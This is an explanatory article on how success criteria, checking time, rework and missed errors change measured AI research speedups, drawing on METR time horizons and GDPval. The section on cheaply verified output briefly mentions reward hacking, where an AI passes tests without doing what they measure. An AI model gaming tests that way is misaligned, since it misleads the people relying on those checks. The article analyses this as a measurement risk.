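# How success criteria change measured AI research speedups

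## What a research speedup figure measures

A research speedup is the factor by which AI cuts the human time that a piece of research takes. AI companies and their outside evaluators use such figures to judge how far AI is already accelerating the development of AI itself. The definition is a ratio:

research speedup = human time without AI ÷ human time with AI, for the same accepted result

An analysis that takes a researcher twelve hours alone and three hours with an AI model's help has a speedup of 4x. A speedup of 1x means no gain, and anything below 1x means the AI slowed the researcher down. The ratio counts only human time. It leaves out the hours an AI runs unattended, which cost money and may delay a project, because the researcher can spend them on other work. Many writers use the word "uplift" instead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*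 (2026) avoids it as a main label because it presupposes an improvement and because different research communities use it for different questions.

A measured speedup depends heavily on what counts as "the same accepted result". In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who use the same model to draft a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the figures against the companies' filings, corrects two and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other accepts the draft after reading it and finishes in six. Their speedups are 2.6x and 15x, but the second analyst's brief still contains two wrong figures, so the results are not the same. Published figures can differ even more. Lijo recounts that OpenAI announced that frontier models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark roughly 100 times faster than experts, while the GDPval paper reported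 a speedup of 1.12x to 1.39x for GPT-5 when an expert reviews each output and redoes what fails.

### The terms

A success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and it can't be interpreted without a definition of success. The success criterion provides that definition by specifying the standard an output must meet, the number of attempts the AI gets, and whether an incomplete result earns any credit. A success threshold is the minimum success rate, often 50% or 80%, at which a kind of task counts as within an AI's reach. An AI with a 60% success rate on a kind of task would meet a 50% threshold but not an 80% one.

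The top of the ratio is the human baseline, the measured time or success rate of skilled people on the same task. The bottom includes the time people spend writing instructions, checking whether the AI's output is correct, and repairing or redoing output they found to be wrong, which is called rework. A missed error is a fault that people accept as correct and that takes up time later, often someone else's. Lijo gives a way to weigh missed errors against the time saved. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with downstream.

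### Ten tasks, five successes

Suppose a researcher gives ten tasks to an AI agent, a language model that can run code and use other tools on its own. Each task would take a skilled person four hours. For each attempt, a person spends 30 minutes writing the instructions and checking the result. The agent gets five of the ten tasks right.

Take the successes alone. By hand they would have needed 20 hours, and they took 2.5 hours of attention, so the speedup is 8x. The arithmetic is fine, but the researcher needed ten results. The five failures used up another 2.5 hours of attention, and doing those tasks by hand takes 20 hours more:

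40 ÷ (5 + 20) = 1.6x

Nearly all of the difference comes from redoing the agent's failed work. Even if briefing the agent and checking its work took no time, the figure would rise only to 40 ÷ 20, or 2x. The example also assumes that the checks catch every failure and that failed attempts produce nothing worth keeping. Either assumption can be false in real work.

The measured speedup also depends on how the results are averaged. The five successful tasks each have a speedup of 8x, and the five failures each have one of about 0.9x (four hours by hand against four and a half with the wasted attempt). The mean of those ten numbers is 4.4x, but the researcher got through the week's work only 1.6 times as fast. Lijo recommends comparing total hours without AI to total hours with it, which is how the 1.6x is calculated. Lijo also constructs an example in which, from the same data, AI adds 21%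 to the time by one average and saves 10% by another.

### Horizon, speedup and the pace of a laboratory

This agent succeeds on half of four-hour tasks, so its 50% time horizon is four hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. METR estimates it from a curve fitted to the agent's results on tasks of many lengths. A time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

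That definition leaves out the human time an attempt takes, which is one reason a horizon does not convert into a speedup. If each attempt in the example needed 90 minutes of attention instead of 30, the agent would have the same four-hour horizon, but the speedup would fall from 1.6x to 1.1x. METR explains in a January 2026 note on the limits of its measure that the conversion would require recording the time a person spends prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand, for tasks of a given length and an AI of a given horizon. Benchmark scores do not include this time, so measuring it takes something like editor logs or screen recordings.

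Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work that an AI takes over. METR reasons that an AI needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. Some tasks where errors are serious and hard to spot are worth handing over only if the AI's success rate is 98% or higher, so a 50% horizon is close to irrelevant for them.

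The human baseline may also overstate how long the work would take an experienced researcher. METR times skilled contractors who have little or no context for a task, and whom it likens to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project well may need far less time. If the researcher in the example could do each "four-hour" task in two hours, the speedup would be 20 ÷ (5 + 10), or 1.3x, with the horizon unchanged. The horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still described capabilities as getting harder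 to measure.

A speedup figure can also describe a whole laboratory's progress, by comparing how quickly its models improve now with how quickly they improved before. This speedup depends on more than researchers' hours. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, works through the calculation, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model of production (Cobb–Douglas, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to the power of its share) implies that a researcher's total output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

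A laboratory's progress also depends on computing power, so it speeds up by less than its researchers' output. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 0.55 for the exponent on labour, which means that a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output multiplies the laboratory's pace by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double that pace through labour alone. The same situation can therefore be described as an eightfold rise in code, a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output or a 1.8-fold rise in the pace of laboratory progress.

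The exponents are guesses, and Kwa treats them as such. The starting figure also depends on an unstated success criterion, because it counts each merged line of code as a unit of output. Kwa's rough central estimate, from an older trial, is that AI-written code uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. If that is right, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and researchers' output only about doubles.

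Observed figures show a similar spread. METR examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, while staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence and pointed out that individual gains are not the same as acceleration of the company.

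### Where a success criterion enters each method

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. Most estimates of speedup come from four kinds of evidence, and each relies on a rule, stated or unstated, for what counts as success.

In a timed benchmark, people and AI agents attempt the same tasks and a program scores the results. The success criterion is explicit for the agents, but the human baseline also depends on one. METR averages the times of successful human attempts and excludes failures, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. However, a failed eight-hour attempt is some evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed human attempts into account, which raised the measured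 AI horizons by 28–47% with no change in what the AI systems did.

A randomised trial assigns tasks at random to be done with or without AI and compares how long they take. For METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers listed issues they needed to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. They were 19% slower with AI; Lijo gets 19% or 24% from the same 246 issues, depending on the summary statistic. Timing in such a trial ends when someone decides the work is finished, and that decision is the success criterion unless an independent auditor inspects the work from both groups. Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond the model's ability. They finished sooner than the control group but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right, so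 measuring only their times would have shown a speedup.

Researchers can estimate a speedup from work logs by reconstructing what people did with AI and estimating how long it would have taken them by hand. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model judged what each session had achieved and how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same. The estimated time savings were between 1.5x and 13x. The instructions to the judge set the success criterion. Work that the user rejected counts for zero minutes, and a user who moves on to a new topic without complaint is treated as having implicitly accepted the earlier work.

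Under that rule, if the researcher openly rejects the five failures among the ten tasks, the judge credits 20 hours of work against five hours of attention. The measured speedup is 4x, because the 20 hours of redoing the failures by hand never appear in the transcripts. If the researcher drops the failures without saying so, the judge may credit those too, and the speedup becomes 40 ÷ 5, or 8x. METR acknowledges that its judge tended to make this mistake. It also points out that logs cover only part of the day. A 4x speedup on four hours of coding, followed by four hours of meetings, comes to 2.5x overall. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, counts a session as successful when it accomplishes what the person set out to do. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't measure whether the result held up afterwards.

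The easiest method is to ask people. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) got a median answer of 3x for speed, but only 1.4x to 2x for the value of the work. Respondents apply their own criteria and answer from memory, which is unreliable here. In METR's earlier trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for related reasons, including the sample size and the framing of the questions.

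Speedup and gain in value differ partly because people change what they work on. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer's old workload of four documents and four changes now takes six hours, a speedup of 1.33x. If the engineer still works eight hours and produces four documents and eight changes, that new workload would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5x. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. In a variant where each code change used to take five hours and AI makes them five times faster, the speedup is 1.67x on the old workload and 3x on the new one. Logs and self-reports tend to capture the new workload, including tasks that nobody would have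 thought worth doing by hand.

Four choices about success can change any of these figures, as the ten tasks show. The first is the success threshold. A researcher who requires an 80% success rate does all ten tasks by hand, so the speedup is 1x. The second is the number of attempts. If a second try at each failed task takes another 30 minutes of attention and succeeds on two of the five, the speedup rises from 1.6x to 2.1x. The third is partial credit, a score between zero and full marks for an incomplete or weaker result. It matters when a failed attempt leaves something usable. If that halves the time needed to redo each failed task, the speedup is 2.7x. The fourth is the standard of acceptance. If a stricter reviewer rejects two of the five successes, the speedup falls to 1.2x.

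## How failed attempts change the time saved

The researcher with ten tasks ended up at 1.6x because half of the agent's attempts failed and the researcher had to redo them. The same reasoning gives a formula for any success rate. Let T be the human time a task takes by hand, c the human time spent writing the instructions and checking the result, and p the chance that the AI's single attempt succeeds. The researcher spends c on every task. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails, the check reveals the failure, and the researcher does the whole task by hand, which takes another T. The expected human time per task is c + (1 − p)T, so the speedup S is

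S = T ÷ (c + (1 − p)T)

With T = 240 minutes and c = 30, S is 1.6x at a success rate of 50%, 3.1x at 80% and 5.7x at 95%. An AI that never failed would reach 8x, and a higher speedup would require spending less time on instructions or checks. The same gain in reliability raises the speedup more when the success rate is already high. Going from 50% to 60% raises it from 1.6x to 1.9x, while going from 90% to 100% raises it from 4.4x to 8x, although both changes save 24 minutes per task.

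Using the AI breaks even when the expected time with it, c + (1 − p)T, equals T, the time the task takes without it. This happens when the success rate p equals c ÷ T, where c is the time spent on an AI attempt. In this example, c is half an hour and T is four hours, so the break-even success rate is 12.5%. A success saves three and a half hours and a noticed failure wastes half an hour, so one success offsets seven failures.

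### Errors that the check misses

Few people would hand over work to an agent that fails seven times in eight, and they would have a good reason: the formula assumes that the check catches every failure. Let m be the share of failures that get past the check, and L the human time that each of these missed errors eventually costs. The speedup becomes

S = T ÷ (c + (1 − p) × [(1 − m)T + mL])

If a quarter of failures go unnoticed and each of those takes ten times the task's length, or 40 hours, the average failure takes 13 hours instead of 4. The speedup falls to 1.3x at a success rate of 80% and to 0.57x at 50%. The break-even success rate rises from 12.5% to about 73%.

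Timing the work only until the researcher accepts the result would hide the time lost to unnoticed failures. At an 80% success rate, the measured time would be 66 minutes per task, a speedup of 3.6x. That looks better than the 3.1x for a researcher who catches every failure, but only because it leaves out the four hours needed to redo each unnoticed one.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) formally models the same asymmetry. A worker who delegates a task spends effort on running the AI and checking its output, and on redoing the task only if the AI erred and the worker noticed. An undetected error adds nothing to the worker's effort. The model counts it as a loss from failure, which the worker and the employer may weigh differently. A worker who bears little of that loss can rationally check less than the employer would want, even without being lazy or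 trusting the AI too much.

Measurements of m and L are scarce. Lijo derives a break-even time for fixing a wrong answer from the experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task just beyond its ability. The control group took 37.7 minutes on average and was right 84.5% of the time. Consultants with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using the model saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. The loss from a wrong answer that reaches a client is probably larger than that.

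Data from ordinary software work point in the same direction but can't establish the cause. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes records from a panel of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As of May 2026, individual developers' gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than those gains.

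The number of errors that slip through also depends on how much the checker trusts the AI. Lijo had an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check 40 financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. In the instructions, each look at the source data counted as 3 minutes and each wrong figure that got out counted as 10 hours. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the instructions' time values, that saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. The experiment tested one model that was following the time values in its prompt, so the result is only suggestive about people.

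More checking should lower m, so c and m are not independent. Lijo models the trade-off by assuming that the chance of finding an error rises with time spent looking, with diminishing returns. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with when missed, further checking saves more time than it takes until the share of outputs that go out with an error falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. A careful worker stops there whether the AI errs 5% or 30% of the time. A better AI therefore reduces checking time but not the share of outputs that go out with an error, until its own error rate drops below 0.85% and checking is no longer worth the time. The result is only approximate if the worker stops at the first error found, and it does not hold under other assumptions about how quickly errors are found.

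### The success rate a task needs

Setting the expected time equal to T in the longer formula gives the break-even success rate:

p = 1 − (T − c) ÷ [(1 − m)T + mL]

For a four-hour task, the required rate ranges from almost nothing to nearly perfect:

| Instructions and checking | Every failure noticed | A quarter missed, each costing 10 times the task | A quarter missed, each costing 100 times the task |
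|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4% | 71% | 96% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 73% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 85% | 98% |

No single success threshold is right for all of these cases. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time, with 30 minutes of instructions and checking, gives a speedup of 5.7x, 3.5x or 0.7x depending on the column. The success rate in the bottom right corner is close to the 98% that METR mentions for work where errors are serious and hard to spot, which may include some safety research. Breaking even is also a low bar, because it saves no time. To halve the time with the same 30 minutes of instructions and checking, an agent needs a 62.5% success rate if every failure is noticed, and about 88% if a quarter of failures go unnoticed and each wastes ten times the task's length.

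Kwa allows for such differences when estimating how much more Anthropic's researchers produce with AI. One version assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in code implies speedups of 22.6x on low-stakes code and 2.8x on high-stakes code. Researchers' total output then grows 2.5-fold, compared with 2.8-fold if AI speeds up all code equally. The cube root is a modelling assumption, so these numbers only illustrate how wide the gap could be.

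### Reviewed, unreviewed and cheaply verified output

METR's January 2026 note on time horizons refers to an "uplift equation" that converts records of human time into a speedup. Thomas Kwa published it in 2025 to answer when AI speeds up a software project even though people write better code than the AI. The equation has a different form for each of three ways of using the AI's output, which Kwa calls regimes.

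In the first regime a person reads everything the AI writes:

S = T ÷ (a + g + v + fT)

T is again the time to do the work by hand. The person spends a minutes writing the prompt, the AI takes g minutes to generate the code, and the person spends v minutes checking it and making minor revisions until it is as good as human-written code. The person rejects a fraction f of the outputs entirely and writes that code by hand. This formula is the basic one with c split into a, g and v, and with f in place of 1 − p. It counts all of the AI's running time, as if the person waits for it to finish.

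If the AI is reliable enough, people may use its output without a full review and accept that some bugs will get through:

S = T ÷ (a + g + bB + fT)

Here b is the added probability of a bug compared with human-written code, and B is the expected loss from a bug, including the time to fix it, lost revenue and harm to other projects. B can exceed T. The expected loss from errors replaces the checking time v.

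The third regime covers work that a program or another AI can verify cheaply, for example because comprehensive tests already exist:

S = T ÷ (a + g + hB + fT)

Bugs now get through only by reward hacking, in which the AI passes the test without doing what the test was supposed to measure. The probability of this is h. The prompt can be shorter because the tests help convey what the person wants, and several attempts can run in parallel. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that such work suits AI agents because an agent that can keep testing its output can notice and correct its mistakes, so one bad decision rarely ruins the attempt.

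The four-hour task shows when to switch between these ways of working. Suppose the prompt takes 10 minutes and the review 20, the person does other work while the AI runs, and a missed error adds 40 hours. With a review that misses a quarter of failures, the expected time is 30 + 780(1 − p) minutes. Without a review, every failure gets through, and the expected time is 10 + 2,400(1 − p) minutes. Working by hand is fastest below a success rate of about 73%, reviewed delegation is fastest from there to 98.8%, and unreviewed delegation is fastest above that. Huang and colleagues prove that such abrupt switches occur generally in delegation when checking takes effort, so a small change in the AI or in a worker's ability to spot errors can change the best choice from careful review to none.

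Establishing that an AI is on the right side of the upper boundary takes many audits. Under a statistical rule that Lijo applies, 95% confidence that fewer than 1.2% of outputs are wrong requires roughly 240 consecutive audited outputs without a failure, all on the same kind of task. Quick verification is also vulnerable to rare failures. If tests replace the 20-minute review and the AI games them in 1% of cases, the expected loss is 24 minutes per task, more than the review took.

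Kwa also derived upper limits on the speedup. If a person waits for the AI while it writes code three times as fast as they would, the speedup can't exceed 3x, however reliable the AI is. For whole projects, Kwa expected more than 5x only if AI wrote better code than people, if the work was easy to verify and reward hacking was rare, or if both prompting and generation became much faster. Working on several things at once would raise these limits.

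A worker can also let the AI carry out several steps and review only the last. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that this saves human time because one check covers the whole chain, but the whole chain is less likely to succeed. Suppose the four-hour task consists of three 80-minute steps, each check takes 30 minutes, and the worker must redo all of a failed chain by hand. If the AI succeeds on each step 90% of the time, checking only the end gives a 2.5x speedup and checking every step gives 2.1x. At 80% per step, checking only the end gives 1.6x and checking every step gives 1.7x.

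### The GDPval calculation

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, reports and slide decks. Experts compare an AI model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, use the results to estimate how long the work would take if an expert tried the model once, reviewed its output and did the task by hand if the output fell short:

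expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Across 220 tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review the model's output. GPT-5 runs for about 4.5 minutes and has a win rate of 39%, the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred its work. If the expert redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, that adds an average of 246 minutes, so the speedup is 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 246), or 1.12x. The same calculation with money, at $361 for the expert's work and $86 for the review, gives a cost saving of 1.18x.

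| Model | Win rate | Speedup, model time only | Speedup, one try | Cost saving, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.90x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.13x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.18x |

The ranking by model time is the exact reverse of the ranking by expected time. GPT-4o runs fastest but would slow the expert down, because its win rate is far below the break-even point of about 28% (roughly the review time divided by the task time). *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (Axios, 2025) pointed out that OpenAI's hundredfold figure includes only running time and billing rates. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones will win more often. But even a model that matched GPT-5's speed and won every comparison would reach only a 3.6x speedup unless review got quicker.

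If the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough, the estimated speedup for GPT-5 rises to 1.39x, while GPT-4o's falls to 0.46x. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this assumption is too harsh on the models, since an expert would improve the prompt after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

The success criterion is the main reason to think the one-try figures are too low. The formula counts only outright wins as successes, although an output that ties with a professional's work is presumably good enough to use. Epoch AI points out that GDPval's public leaderboard reports both a win rate and a rate for wins plus ties, so anyone reusing the formula has to choose between them. Many losing outputs were usable too. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing outputs, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about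 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only unusable outputs, at most about 18% would need redoing and the speedup would be at least 2.2x.

Other omissions make the formula overstate the time saved. It includes no time for writing the prompt, and GDPval's prompts contain the full context, which people at work often have to piece together first. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the prompts by leaving out some of that context. The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every bad output, and it leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs catastrophic, which is at most 1.8% of all its outputs. If a reviewer missed a quarter of those, and each miss wasted about four working weeks, the losses would cancel out the 44 minutes that GPT-5 saves per task.

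The paper also leaves out the time professionals spend reviewing human work, and the possibility that the human's version is unsatisfactory too. Counting either would make the results more favorable to AI. The estimate of review time could also be too high, because it comes from graders who were comparing at least two pieces of work.

### Where the formula breaks down

Redoing a failed task from scratch is often the worst option, since a person may be able to repair the output. Lijo recalculates GPT-5's one-try speedup on GDPval, assuming repairs take anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, and gets a range from 1.12x, the published estimate, to 3.56x. Narrowing that range would require data on repair times as well as the win rate.

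Time spent diagnosing failures reduces the speedup from AI. The formula includes the time to notice a failure in a fixed checking time, but METR expects more capable AIs to fail in more complicated ways. Suppose an improved agent fails on 10% of four-hour tasks instead of 20%, but each remaining failure takes an extra four hours to diagnose. The expected time is still 78 minutes per task, and the speedup is still 3.1x.

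Average success rates can mislead in a similar way. The GDPval estimate multiplies an average failure rate by an average task length, but models win most often on tasks under two hours and less often as tasks get longer. Failures therefore tend to fall on the tasks that take longest to redo. If one task takes an hour and has an 80% success rate, and another takes ten hours and has a 20% success rate, multiplying the averages gives 165 minutes of redoing per task, but the correct figure is 246 minutes.

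Finally, the time saved depends on whether people wait for an agent or do other work while it runs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* found that developers with access to AI spent only about 4% of their time waiting for it, but agents now run for much longer. If an agent needs an hour for the four-hour task and succeeds 80% of the time, the speedup is 1.7x for someone who waits and 3.1x for someone who spends the whole hour on other work. Real cases fall in between and are hard to time. In a follow-up experiment by METR (2026), some developers had trouble reporting how long a task had taken because they had worked on unrelated tasks while the agent ran. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for people running several agents at once.

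People who run several agents at once may gain the most. Among the seven METR staff whose Claude Code transcripts METR analysed, the one with the largest estimated time savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR can't tell whether running agents in parallel caused the difference, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable. But METR suspects that its earlier trial, in which developers worked on one issue at a time, understated how much AI could help them.

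## Measuring at 50%, 80% or 99% success

AI systems succeed less often as tasks get longer, so an AI's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate METR requires. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%.

### From test runs to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, using 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take more than a day of work. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the human contractors' times on successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

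Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the runs. Kwa and colleagues converted continuous scores into success or failure using a cut-off that represents human performance. They also gave less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that one family could not dominate the result.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results. Kwa and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the logarithm of task length as the predictor. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 minutes to 20 is as large as the step from 4 hours to 8. The fitted curve is

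P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h50)^b)

where P(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks of length t, h50 is the 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h50, the term in brackets is 1 + 1 and the success rate is one half. A success rate of 80% requires (t ÷ h50)^b to equal a quarter, so

h80 = h50 × 4^(−1/b)

For any other success rate q, the same steps give a horizon of h50 × ((1 − q) ÷ q)^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is a ninety-ninth of it. A flatter curve widens these gaps. If b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about 1/2,100 of it.

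The curve describes an average over tasks, and few individual tasks behave like the average. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon at the time. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a researcher deciding what to delegate, this is much better than a 50% chance of success on every task. A researcher who could recognise in advance the tasks the agent always fails, and did not delegate them, would see it succeed on about three-quarters of the others.

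### Horizons at both thresholds

The table gives METR's figures as first published. The ratio and the steepness b follow from the two horizons by the formula above.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least 4 | at most 1.0 |

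The two GPT-5 figures come from METR's report on that model, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, is approximate. It comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where Naam describes METR's chart.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon did not quite double. Progress in 2025 would have looked slow from the 80% figures alone. The 80% horizon then grew about ninefold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview.

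Some of this unevenness is probably noise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It compared METR's method, which fits a separate steepness for each AI, with a version another METR researcher had tried, which fits one steepness for all of them. On eleven of twelve measures, the shared version was better at predicting results it had not been fitted to. If every AI has the same steepness, the ratio between the two horizons is also the same for every AI, and an 80% chart is the 50% chart with every horizon divided by the same number.

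Nguyen and Fithian also let the data determine how difficulty for an AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. They found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Three of the four 80% horizons in the table are in that flat range. If a 25-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 5-minute one, it is hard to determine the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, and the difference between horizons of 15 and 27 minutes means little.

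METR has since revised several of the 50% figures. In January 2026 it re-estimated 14 models after enlarging its task suite to 228 tasks and moving to new testing software (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes to 320, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56 to 60 and GPT-5 from 138 to 214, while two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The changes came mainly from the different tasks and from random variation between runs. The new interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, narrower than before but still wide. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, the penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Comparisons between rows of the table are therefore rough.

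The success threshold affects the measured time horizon more than its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 and the 80% horizon every 204 days, a difference well within the margin of error. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter throughout, so models reached a given task length later under the stricter threshold. At a doubling every 204 days, a fivefold gap is a delay of about 16 months.

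Errors in the human task times affect both thresholds in the same way. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, both horizons halve and the ratio between them stays the same.

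By 2026 the main problem with measuring 50% horizons was a shortage of tasks that the best models could not do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Kinniment and colleagues therefore added harder tasks in November 2026. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the ratios for the first three models in the table also held for these harder tasks, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an extrapolated 80% horizon of somewhere between 2.5 and 7 hours.

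Results were weaker where success depended on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. On work like that, the AI meets neither a 50% nor an 80% success threshold, so the choice between them makes no difference.

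### The same week at different thresholds

To see how much the threshold matters for a research speedup, suppose a researcher spends eight hours of a 40-hour week on each of five bands of task length. An AI succeeds on 95% of tasks in the shortest band, 85% in the second, 65% in the third and 55% in the fourth. The researcher never delegates tasks in the longest band. Instructing the AI and checking its work takes a quarter of the time the researcher would need to do the task by hand, and the checks catch every failure.

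If the researcher delegates every band with a success rate above 50%, four bands take two hours each and the last takes eight. That makes 16 hours, a speedup of 2.5x, before counting failed work. The failure rates in the four bands add up to 100%, so redoing the failures takes as long as one undelegated band, or eight hours. The week's work then takes 24 hours, and the speedup is 1.67x.

| Researcher delegates bands above | Hours, ignoring failures | Speedup | Hours, with rework | Speedup |
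|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 2.5x | 24 | 1.67x |
| 80% | 28 | 1.43x | 29.6 | 1.35x |
| 90% | 34 | 1.18x | 34.4 | 1.16x |
| 99% | 40 | 1x | 40 | 1x |

Ignoring failures inflates the result by half under the 50% rule but by only 6% under the 80% rule, so a report that leaves out rework is much less misleading if it uses a strict threshold. But the 80% rule saves less time in this particular week, because it keeps the researcher from delegating two bands that would have saved 5.6 hours even after all the rework. Delegating them would have saved time because delegation here breaks even at a success rate of only 25%.

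Under the break-even formula for missed errors, the appropriate success threshold depends on how much time a failure loses. If instructions and checking take a quarter of the time needed to do the task by hand, a 50% threshold suits work in which an average failure loses 1.5 times the by-hand time. An 80% threshold suits work in which it loses 3.75 times the by-hand time, and a 99% threshold suits work in which it loses 75 times. For a four-hour task, these losses are six, 15 and 300 hours. A researcher who can estimate the time lost to a typical failure can use that estimate to choose a threshold. The round-number thresholds on published charts are not based on such estimates.

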